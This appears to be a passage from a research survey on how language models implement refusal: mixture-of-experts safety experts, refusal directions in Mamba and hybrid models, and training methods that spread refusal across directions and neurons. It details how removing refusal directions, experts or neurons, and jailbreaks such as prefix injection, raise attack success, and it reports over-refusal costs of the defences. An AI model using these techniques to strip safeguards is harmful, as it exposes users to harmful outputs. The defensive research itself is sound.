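Some researchers claim that a few of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model are "safety experts", which harmful requests activate and which produce the refusal. *SAFEx* (2025) made this claim early, based on how often each expert is active. It lists the experts most active on plain harmful requests, drops those that are also among the most active on jailbroken versions, and treats the rest as controlling refusal. Disabling 12 such experts out of 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered refusal of harmful requests from 93.6% to 71.6%. In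 Mixtral-8x7B, disabling two lowered it from 70.8% to 51.2%. However, the main results don't include a comparison with disabling random experts. Each expert in Mixtral has 176 million weights, so disabling any two might impair the model.

### How counting can create a safety expert

*SAFEx* counts one expert per token in each layer, although Qwen3-30B-A3B selects eight. Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two. The router gives expert A a score of 1.02 and expert B a score of 0.98 on every harmful request, and swaps those scores on every harmless one. The other two experts always score lower, so A and B process every request.

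| What the researcher counts for expert A | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often A scores highest | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| How often the router selects A | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| A's share of the weight | 51% | 49% | 2 points |

Counting only the top expert makes A look like a dedicated safety expert, when its role has hardly changed.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found a similar effect in real models in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE-1B-7B, and recorded the highest-weighted expert for each prompt's last five tokens. In GPT-OSS, a few experts ranked first much more often on harmful prompts, but this meant little because the top expert had only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth.

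The researchers measured concentration by entropy, which is low when a few experts account for most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. When they counted every selected expert, entropy rose by 38% in GPT-OSS and, by their figures, about 44% in OLMoE. It barely changed in Mixtral, where the differences were already spread out. Much of the apparent concentration therefore depended on which experts were counted, although some of the rise may come from including more experts with small differences.

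This problem is less serious in models where one expert dominates. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) puts the top expert's usual weight in Qwen3-30B-A3B at about 0.42, compared with 0.125 if all eight selected experts had equal weight. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) cites work in which the top expert's output was close to the output of all the selected experts combined.

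Differences in routing may also reflect what a request is about. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared routing for a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request. In three models, routing differed less between these two answers than between refusals of different requests. Prompting a model to refuse a coding question changed its routing much less than switching from coding to translation did.

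### Do the frequently used experts carry refusal?

An expert that processes every prompt could still cause refusals, because its output depends on its input. Marbut and colleagues therefore computed a refusal direction from each expert's outputs. They compared subtracting one expert's direction with subtracting the usual direction, which is computed from the whole stream. Subtracting the whole-stream direction produced attack success rates of 66% to 94%, depending on the model and system prompt.

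The attack success rate averaged 78% of the whole-stream rate with a single expert chosen from any layer, and 54% with one from the layer where the whole-stream direction worked best. These percentages include harmful answers that the models gave without any intervention. OLMoE gave such answers to 64% of requests when it had no system prompt. Counting only the increase caused by the intervention lowers the averages to about 73% and 45%. In Mixtral, the expert from the layer where the whole-stream direction worked best caused no increase.

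A single expert's output can therefore carry much of the refusal signal, but it is hard to predict from routing which expert will do so. Across the nine combinations of model and system prompt, the correlation between an expert's routing difference and its effect on refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. The study also compared experts with large routing differences against randomly chosen ones. Without a system prompt, the average attack success rates were as follows.

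| Model | Experts chosen by routing | Random experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32% | 12% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 23% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 27% | 28% |

Routing helped to find effective directions only in GPT-OSS, and this also held with safety-related system prompts. *SAFEx* tested the effect of removing an expert, not which direction the expert writes, so this result doesn't directly refute it. But a large routing difference alone is weak evidence that an expert carries refusal.

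### Training the experts that jailbreaks use

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that training all of a model's weights can improve safety largely by routing harmful prompts to experts that already refuse. The other experts would remain unsafe, and a new jailbreak might reach them.

RASA starts with pairs of prompts, each made up of a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. It labels experts "safety-critical" if they are more active on the jailbroken versions. This is nearly the opposite of *SAFEx*, where the important experts are active when the model refuses. RASA then alternates between training the selected experts to refuse, with the router frozen, and training the router to route jailbroken prompts more like the plain versions, with the experts frozen. It trains the router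 by reducing the KL divergence between the routing probabilities for the two versions.

The table shows results after training on three kinds of jailbreak together.

| Model | Harmless answers to the three kinds, before | After | Harmless XSTest prompts refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 47%, 10%, 24% | 100%, 100%, 98% | 17% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4%, 4%, 9% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 5% | 24% |

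The gains came with more over-refusal, especially in Qwen, although training all the weights raised over-refusal much further, to between 50% and 97%. Protection also depended on which jailbreaks were in the training data. After training only on persuasion prompts, Qwen gave harmless answers to 0% of one of the other two kinds of jailbreak and 6% of the other.

Liang and colleagues tested whether safety depended on rerouting by forcing trained versions of OLMoE to use the original model's routing while reading the prompt. The share of harmless answers fell from 99–100% to 54–61% in the fully trained model, but only to 94–96% with RASA. The test favours RASA because RASA trains the experts with the router frozen. Full training adjusts the router and experts together, so restoring the old routing may break a working combination, as happened in some of the hybrids made by weight transplantation.

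Resetting RASA's selected experts to their original weights lowered the share of harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while resetting the same number of random experts lowered it to 92%. Copying the trained experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%. These results show that most of the new behaviour is in the experts RASA trained, which is unsurprising, but they don't show that refusal was there before training.

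It is also uncertain whether the important experts are in early layers. In OLMoE, 86% to 96% of the selections came from the first four of 16 layers, but the average difference in activity was similar at every depth. Early layers varied more from batch to batch, so they more often produced differences large enough for selection.

Another way to avoid depending on the router is to train shared experts, which some models apply to every token. Meng and colleagues trained small additions to these experts, at most 0.25% of a model's weights. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests fell from 61.3% to 8.5% in DeepSeekMoE-16B and from 20.7% to 2.4% in GLM-4.7-Flash. The rate on jailbreaks fell by a smaller proportion, from 53.6% to 33.8% in GLM. Developers can therefore strengthen refusal without changing the router or the experts it selects, but the tests of general ability did not measure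 whether the models wrongly refused harmless requests.

### Refusal without attention

Attention gives each token access to every earlier one. A state-space model instead carries a running state, a summary of fixed size that it updates at each token. In the Mamba design, the update for an input x is roughly

new state = e^(ΔA) × old state + ΔB × x

output = C × new state + D × x

A and D are fixed after training, while the model computes Δ, B and C for each token. The step size Δ controls how much the token changes the state. Suppose the old state is 4, x is 3, A is −1 and B is 1. If Δ is 0.1, the new state is about 3.9. If Δ is 2, the new state is about 6.5, and nearly all of it comes from the new token.

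*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has a residual stream but no attention or MLPs. On prompts matched for wording, a probe on Δ ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 95% of the time, and a probe on the layer's output did so 99% of the time. But holding Δ constant left refusal unchanged, so this is another case where a probe can read harm from a component that refusal doesn't depend on.

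The researchers computed a refusal direction from the layer outputs before these joined the residual stream. They used a detector to flag harmful prompts and strengthened the direction throughout the model's answers to those prompts. They tested 200 harmful prompts with each kind of jailbreak.

| Jailbreak | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection, which pushes the model towards a compliant opening | 98.0% | 5.0% |
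| Persona role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% |

Over-refusal stayed at 12% on the main test only because the detector did not fire on those harmless prompts. Strengthening the direction on every prompt raised over-refusal to 86%. A simple rule that returned a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired worked just as well as a defence. The experiment is more useful as causal evidence, because it shows that strengthening one direction can make a model without attention refuse. Removing the direction raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 10.5% to 41.5%, so refusal also partly depends on it.

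Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that researchers have to compute the refusal direction from each layer's fresh output. At the strengths they used, a direction computed from the accumulated stream made Falcon-Mamba's answers degenerate. One computed from the fresh output gave an attack success rate of 6%, whether they added it to that output or to the stream. This result is more about how to estimate a usable direction than about where refusal sits. The stream direction also worked in a narrow range of lower strengths, and Arditi and colleagues computed all their directions for 13 transformers from the stream.

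### Is it the same direction in every architecture?

The researchers ran the same prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba and found the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations. They then rotated Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba's space and removed it there. The attack success rate rose to 44.0%, about as high as when they removed Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction. With a random direction, the rate was 9.0%.

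They interpret this as a shared representation, because a rotation can't create a new direction. But a rotation of 4,096 dimensions has over eight million adjustable numbers, and they fitted it on harmful and harmless prompts. It could have matched the main difference between those prompts across the two models, even if the models represent harm differently in other ways. The result is stronger evidence that both models have a direction with a similar effect on refusal.

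Zamba2-7B is a hybrid model with both attention and Mamba layers. Removing the rotated direction from its Mamba outputs raised the attack success rate from 8.9% to 93.3%, compared with 22.8% for a random direction. Removing it from the attention outputs raised the rate only to 16.7%. Zamba2 uses attention only at intervals, which may explain part of the difference between the layers, but its refusal clearly doesn't depend on attention alone. Different kinds of layer can also work together. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrids with linear attention, a variant that needs less compute than ordinary attention, the linear layers help determine what ordinary attention retrieves.

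Refusal therefore doesn't require attention, as long as something else carries information about the request to the start of the answer. In Falcon-Mamba, the running state can do this.

A different architecture can change the token position where refusal is found more than it changes how refusal works. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that one direction controls refusal in these models too, but that researchers can read it at template tokens before the user's instruction. In a left-to-right model, those tokens can't contain any information about the request, because the model processes them before the request.

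## Does spreading refusal over several pathways make it sturdier?

The developers of most models described so far trained them to refuse without choosing where refusal would sit. In many of these models, removing one direction is enough to end the behaviour. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) calls such a safeguard fail-open, because the model complies when part of the safeguard breaks. With a fail-closed safeguard, the model would keep refusing after a partial failure, like an electric lock that stays shut in a power cut.

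### Several features but no backup

The concept cones found by Wollschläger and colleagues show that several directions can affect refusal, but these directions do not necessarily serve as backups for one another. When Coalson and Hong removed the difference-of-means direction from four chat models, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%, so any other directions in these models did not make up for the loss.

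The earlier example of a model that adds up three contributions shows why. Without the largest contribution, the other two fell short of the threshold for refusing. To serve as backups, they would have to pass that threshold by themselves or increase when the largest disappears.

Jailbreaks exploit this weakness without direct access to the model's internals. Coalson and Hong found that six types of jailbreak all weakened the refusal direction, by up to 83%. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) provide causal evidence in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They took jailbreaks that had worked on three chat models and reset the direction to its usual value for harmful requests, and most of the jailbreaks stopped working.

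### Hardening one direction

ReFAT trains a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is removed from some of its runs. The direction moves as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four training steps. Removing the direction from Llama-3-8B produced an attack success rate of 53.3% before ReFAT and 10.4% after. In Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 92.8% to 18.8%. Llama still answered about 97% of the harmless XSTest prompts. In some of the jailbreaks that still worked, Llama answered in another language or in slang, which the English instructions used to compute the direction did not cover.

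*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one direction computed before training. Its method, DeepRefusal, selects each layer with probability p, then each token in the selected layers with probability p, and removes the direction from the activations at those points. When p is 0.5, this affects about a quarter of the activations at any one time. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, as in the recovery examples that extend refusal to later tokens. The results for Llama-3-8B depend heavily on p.

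| p | Attack success with the refusal direction removed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Over-refusal rose by only five points between 0.3 and 0.5, so it can't explain the sudden improvement there. Above 0.5, the main change is that the model refuses harmless prompts more often.

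The two papers differ on whether to recompute the direction. When Xie, Zhang and colleagues recomputed it in Llama-3-8B, removing the direction after training still gave an attack success rate of 75.8%. They found the recomputed directions unstable, although ReFAT had used them successfully in the same model.

Training a model to refuse without one fixed direction can leave it partly dependent on a new one. After DeepRefusal training, removing Llama-2-7B's original refusal direction had no effect, but removing the trained model's own refusal direction gave an attack success rate of 36.9%.

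### Removing every direction found so far

Coalson and Hong's method deals with this by never giving a direction back. Each round has three steps:

1. Search the current model for a direction whose removal stops refusal, using the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Add it to the list of directions from earlier rounds, and remove the whole list from the model's activations on harmful requests, at every layer and token.
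3. Train the model to refuse anyway.

They repeat this for ten rounds and keep the version that does best on 50 separate harmful prompts.

Removing several directions takes some care if they aren't perpendicular. Suppose the first two are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an activation is (2, 3, 5). Removing the first gives (0, 3, 5). Removing the second from that gives (−1.44, 1.08, 5), which has a component along the first direction again. Coalson and Hong therefore compute perpendicular vectors that span the same space, put them side by side in a matrix Q, and remove everything in that space at once:

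h′ = h − QQᵀh

In the example, this gives (0, 0, 5).

Training uses two losses. For a harmful request x with a refusal y, the first is

L_safe = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, with the listed directions removed)

This is small only if the model finds each word of the refusal probable without any of the directions it used before. The easiest way to achieve that would be to refuse everything, so the second loss keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's:

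L_useful = Σ KL(original model's probabilities ‖ trained model's probabilities)

L_useful is summed over the tokens of a harmless answer, with nothing removed from the activations. The total loss is L_safe + λ L_useful, with λ set to 1. L_useful is essential. Gemma-2-2B answered only 40.8% of harmless prompts when λ was 0, and 94.5% when it was 2.

### Fewer jailbreaks, with some over-refusal

Coalson and Hong tested five chat models on six types of jailbreak. Three of the jailbreak types searched for new prompts against each trained model, which is a harder test than reusing old prompts. The attack success rates below are averages over all six types.

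| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless XSTest prompts answered before | Answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

The average attack success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. The reported 88.5% compliance with harmless prompts is an average of two tests. The trained models answered 97.5% of ordinary instructions and 79.6% of the XSTest prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless. The original models had answered 92.4% of the XSTest prompts. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted only refusals that used stock phrases. Accuracy on general tests fell by about half a point.

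DeepRefusal did worse on both counts in the same tests, with an average attack success rate of 3.3% and 59.6% of XSTest prompts answered. Latent adversarial training, which pushes a model's activations towards harmful answers and trains it to resist, came closest to the fail-closed method. Its attack success rate was 2.1%, which was not statistically significantly different from the fail-closed method's 1.6% (p = 0.051). The case for the fail-closed method therefore rests on over-refusal and computation, because latent adversarial training left the models answering only 61.2% of the XSTest prompts and needs about five times as much computation per training step.

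Some trade-off like this seems hard to avoid. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares several training methods and finds none that both spreads refusal across components and meets its other criteria without a drawback. ORPO, a preference-based method, produced a model that refused 31.6% of harmless XSTest prompts.

The fail-closed models also have weaknesses. One type of jailbreak, which scrambles the wording of the request, still worked on Gemma-2-9B 21.5% of the time. When given the first few words of a harmful answer, Llama-3-8B continued it in 83.5% to 87.5% of cases. Having backup directions for refusal evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will still refuse once a harmful answer has begun, and Coalson and Hong suggest that some models also need training on harmful openings.

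### Do the backups work independently?

To check whether they had created real backups, Coalson and Hong removed the ten directions from the trained Llama-3-8B one after another. With all ten removed, the attack success rate had risen only from 0% to 1%. It climbed steadily to 97% in a comparison model whose training had removed only the newest direction in each round. That model also had several directions that could cause refusal when added, so the number of such directions is weak evidence of redundancy. Redundancy depended on whether the model had been trained to refuse with all of them removed at once.

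It is less certain that the ten directions are themselves the backups. If the model still refuses when all ten are removed, something else is producing the refusal. Only the first five were noticeably active on harmful requests, and the researchers suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction captures. Training also included almost exactly this test. A stricter test would be to search the finished model for an eleventh direction and remove it along with the other ten.

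The first five directions help explain why jailbreaks fail. Two of the attack types weakened the first two directions by 53% to 58% but the next three by only 25% to 45%, and no attack suppressed all five.

### Spreading refusal over neurons

Two methods from August 2026 apply the same idea to neurons. One of them, *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), protects refusal while a developer fine-tunes a model for another task, such as classifying film reviews. At each layer, it trains a linear probe for harmful requests and picks the 5% of neurons with the largest weights in that probe. The model learns to refuse both normally and with these neurons set to zero, and a third loss keeps its output probabilities similar in the two cases. The method fits new probes every 200 steps, so if different neurons come to have the largest weights, those are set to zero instead.

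The main test removed the neurons most associated with safety from the finished models. The attack success rate was then 4% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, compared with 81% to 89% in the undefended models. After five successive rounds of finding and removing neurons in Llama, the rate was 9%, compared with 83% for the undefended model.

It is less clear why this worked. Training on refusals without suppressing any neurons left the attack success rate at 71%. Also training on refusals with the neurons suppressed, but without the third loss, gave 78%, which is no better. Training the model to refuse without its main neurons was therefore not enough, and the improvement depended on the third loss, which keeps the two sets of outputs similar. The evaluation measures only harmful answers and accuracy on the fine-tuning task, so a model could do well on both while refusing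 many harmless questions.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, choose neurons by their estimated effect on refusal instead of by what a probe can read from them. Their method is called Distributed Safety Alignment. With L as the loss on a refusal and a as a neuron's activation, the score is the average of

max(0, −a × ∂L/∂a)

This estimates how much less probable the refusal would become if the neuron were zero. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient −0.1 scores 0.2. With a gradient of +0.1 it scores 0, because removing it should make refusal more probable. The method keeps the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons at zero throughout training. It also switches off a random 15% of the rest at each step, so that refusal doesn't come to depend on another small group. The model also trains on harmless examples with neurons switched off in the same way, which teaches it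 to stay useful.

The researchers then ranked the neurons of each finished model again and removed about 3,700 of them. After this removal, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 279 of 313 requests, and the trained version to 9. Two further rounds, which brought the total to about 10,200 neurons, raised the trained version's count to 38 and then 39, still far below the original model's count after one round. On XSTest, over-refusal rose only from 4.0% to 4.8%.

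Ordinary training on the same refusals, or training with only one of the two kinds of disruption, brought the 279 down to between 21 and 38, so most of the improvement did not require the full method. The researchers also chose 8,000 partly based on results from the attacks they report, so performance against a new attack could be worse.

Spreading refusal over more neurons does not necessarily spread it over more directions. When Xie, Shi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their trained Qwen2.5-7B, it answered 289 of 313 requests harmfully, almost as many as the original model's 299. Its refusal neurons may still all write to one direction, like the Thai and Italian neurons in the earlier example. The same training did help in Llama-3.2-3B, where the count fell from 133 to 17.

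The fail-closed method also seems to give some protection against neuron removal. In three of the four original models, Coalson and Hong could remove enough neurons to push the attack success rate to 85% while general accuracy fell by less than 8%. After fail-closed training, the models generally lost about 19% of their accuracy before the rate reached 85%.

### Pictures that pass every backup

Xie, Shi and colleagues also trained two vision-language models, changing only the MLPs of the language backbone. They tested them on harmful requests written out as images and on unsafe pictures. The table gives the number of harmful answers out of 313.

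| Model and input | Original | Trained | Original, neurons removed | Trained, neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, written requests | 158 | 0 | 174 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unsafe pictures | 212 | 2 | 169 | 10 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, written requests | 267 | 1 | 228 | 20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unsafe pictures | 283 | 182 | 243 | 231 |

In Qwen, a change to the backbone protected against both written requests in images and unsafe pictures. In LLaVA, it worked almost perfectly for written requests, but the model still responded harmfully to more than half of the unsafe pictures. This fits the earlier evidence that vision-language models handle a written request in a picture much like typed text. LLaVA may extract too little information about the harm in a photograph for any refusal mechanism to work, however many copies of it the model has. The safety datasets named in the paper are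 all text, but its method allows for images, so it is unclear how much the training itself differed between the routes.

Extra refusal pathways help less when a single fault can make them all fail. Suppose a model has three pathways, and each misses 10% of harmful pictures. If the misses were independent, all three would fail on only 0.1% of those pictures. But if the image encoder or the interface loses the harmful content in 8% of them, all three pathways will miss that 8%, and so would any added pathway. Redundancy in the backbone protects against damage to the backbone and against jailbreaks that suppress only part of it, but it can't recover information lost before reaching the backbone.

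The same limit probably applies to languages a model knows poorly, such as Yoruba and Zulu in Llama-3.1-8B. In those languages, extra pathways that start from the model's late layers would receive little signal that a request is harmful.

### Where else to put a safeguard

A developer who wants to protect several input routes could strengthen the shared mechanism, train on each route, or add a separate check. Strengthening the shared mechanism is the easiest option, since typed examples are plentiful and any improvement may carry over to other routes. Examples include training the neurons that text, images and audio share, and subtracting the average image before testing for harm. The LLaVA result shows how this option can fail, and a low attack success rate on written requests would not have revealed the problem.

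Training on each route can teach the model to recognise harm it currently misses, if it also updates the parts of the model that lose the information. Gao and colleagues did something like this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B by turning their harmful and harmless training requests into images. After safety neurons were removed, attacks succeeded 2% of the time for harmful requests in image form and 1% for unsafe pictures, compared with 99% and 96% without the defence. They did not train a second version on typed requests, so the benefit of using images is unknown. The drawback of training on each route is that it requires harmful examples in every form.

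A separate check of the model's answer can catch harmful text however the request arrived, and it keeps working even if the main model's refusal fails completely. However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the check, whereas a safeguard in the weights comes with the model. This difference matters much less when a company runs the model on its own servers, because users can't remove either safeguard. Input checks are more prone to misreading than answer checks, because they have to recognise the harm in a picture or recording themselves.

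Gao and colleagues compared their method, NeuronGuard, with three input defences on typed jailbreaks. In Llama-3.1-8B, NeuronGuard let through at most 1% of attacks, while the best of the three let through 8% to 15%, depending on the type of attack. None of the three was a separately trained guard model or checked the answer for harm. Xie, Zhang and colleagues left such filters out of their comparison because developers can combine them with safety training. Coalson and Hong likewise say their defence complements those that operate during use.

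The five training methods in this section therefore don't show which of these options to choose. None of the papers compares all three on the same model, and none tests spoken requests. A useful experiment would start with a model that accepts text, images and speech, then train one version to refuse typed requests and another to refuse the same requests in all three forms. Adding a guard model to each version, and to the original, would show how much the separate check contributes. The test set should include harmless requests in all three forms, and harmful photographs without words, so that the model can't detect the harm by reading text.
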